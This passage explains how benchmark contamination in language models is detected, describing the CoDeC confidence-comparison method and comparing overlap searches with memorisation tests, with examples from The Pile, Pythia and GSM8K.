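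Testing the model directly can help with both problems. A method called CoDeC measures the probability that a model assigns to a benchmark item, first on its own and then after other items from the same benchmark. The added items usually make an unfamiliar dataset easier to predict because they reveal its style and format. If the model has memorised the dataset, they help little and may disrupt its recall. CoDeC therefore treats a fall in confidence across many items as a sign of contamination. It needs no access to the training corpus, but it assesses only the dataset as a whole and, unlike a corpus search, doesn't show which document caused the contamination.

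In the most lenient settings, Singh and colleagues could flag up to about 90% of some mathematics and coding benchmarks in The Pile, yet the Pythia models, which were trained on that corpus, showed no measurable gain on GSM8K. Xu and colleagues' much stricter test had found no dirty GSM8K questions in The Pile. An illustration of CoDeC likewise uses GSM8K as a dataset that a Pythia model has not seen. Short matches were evidently a poor guide to memorisation here, and a strict overlap threshold was more accurate.

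Overlap searches and memorisation tests can disagree. High overlap with no sign of memorisation suggests that the model saw the item too rarely or too early in training to retain it. Strong signs of memorisation with little overlap suggest that the search missed reworded copies, or that the relevant text was in data nobody scanned.
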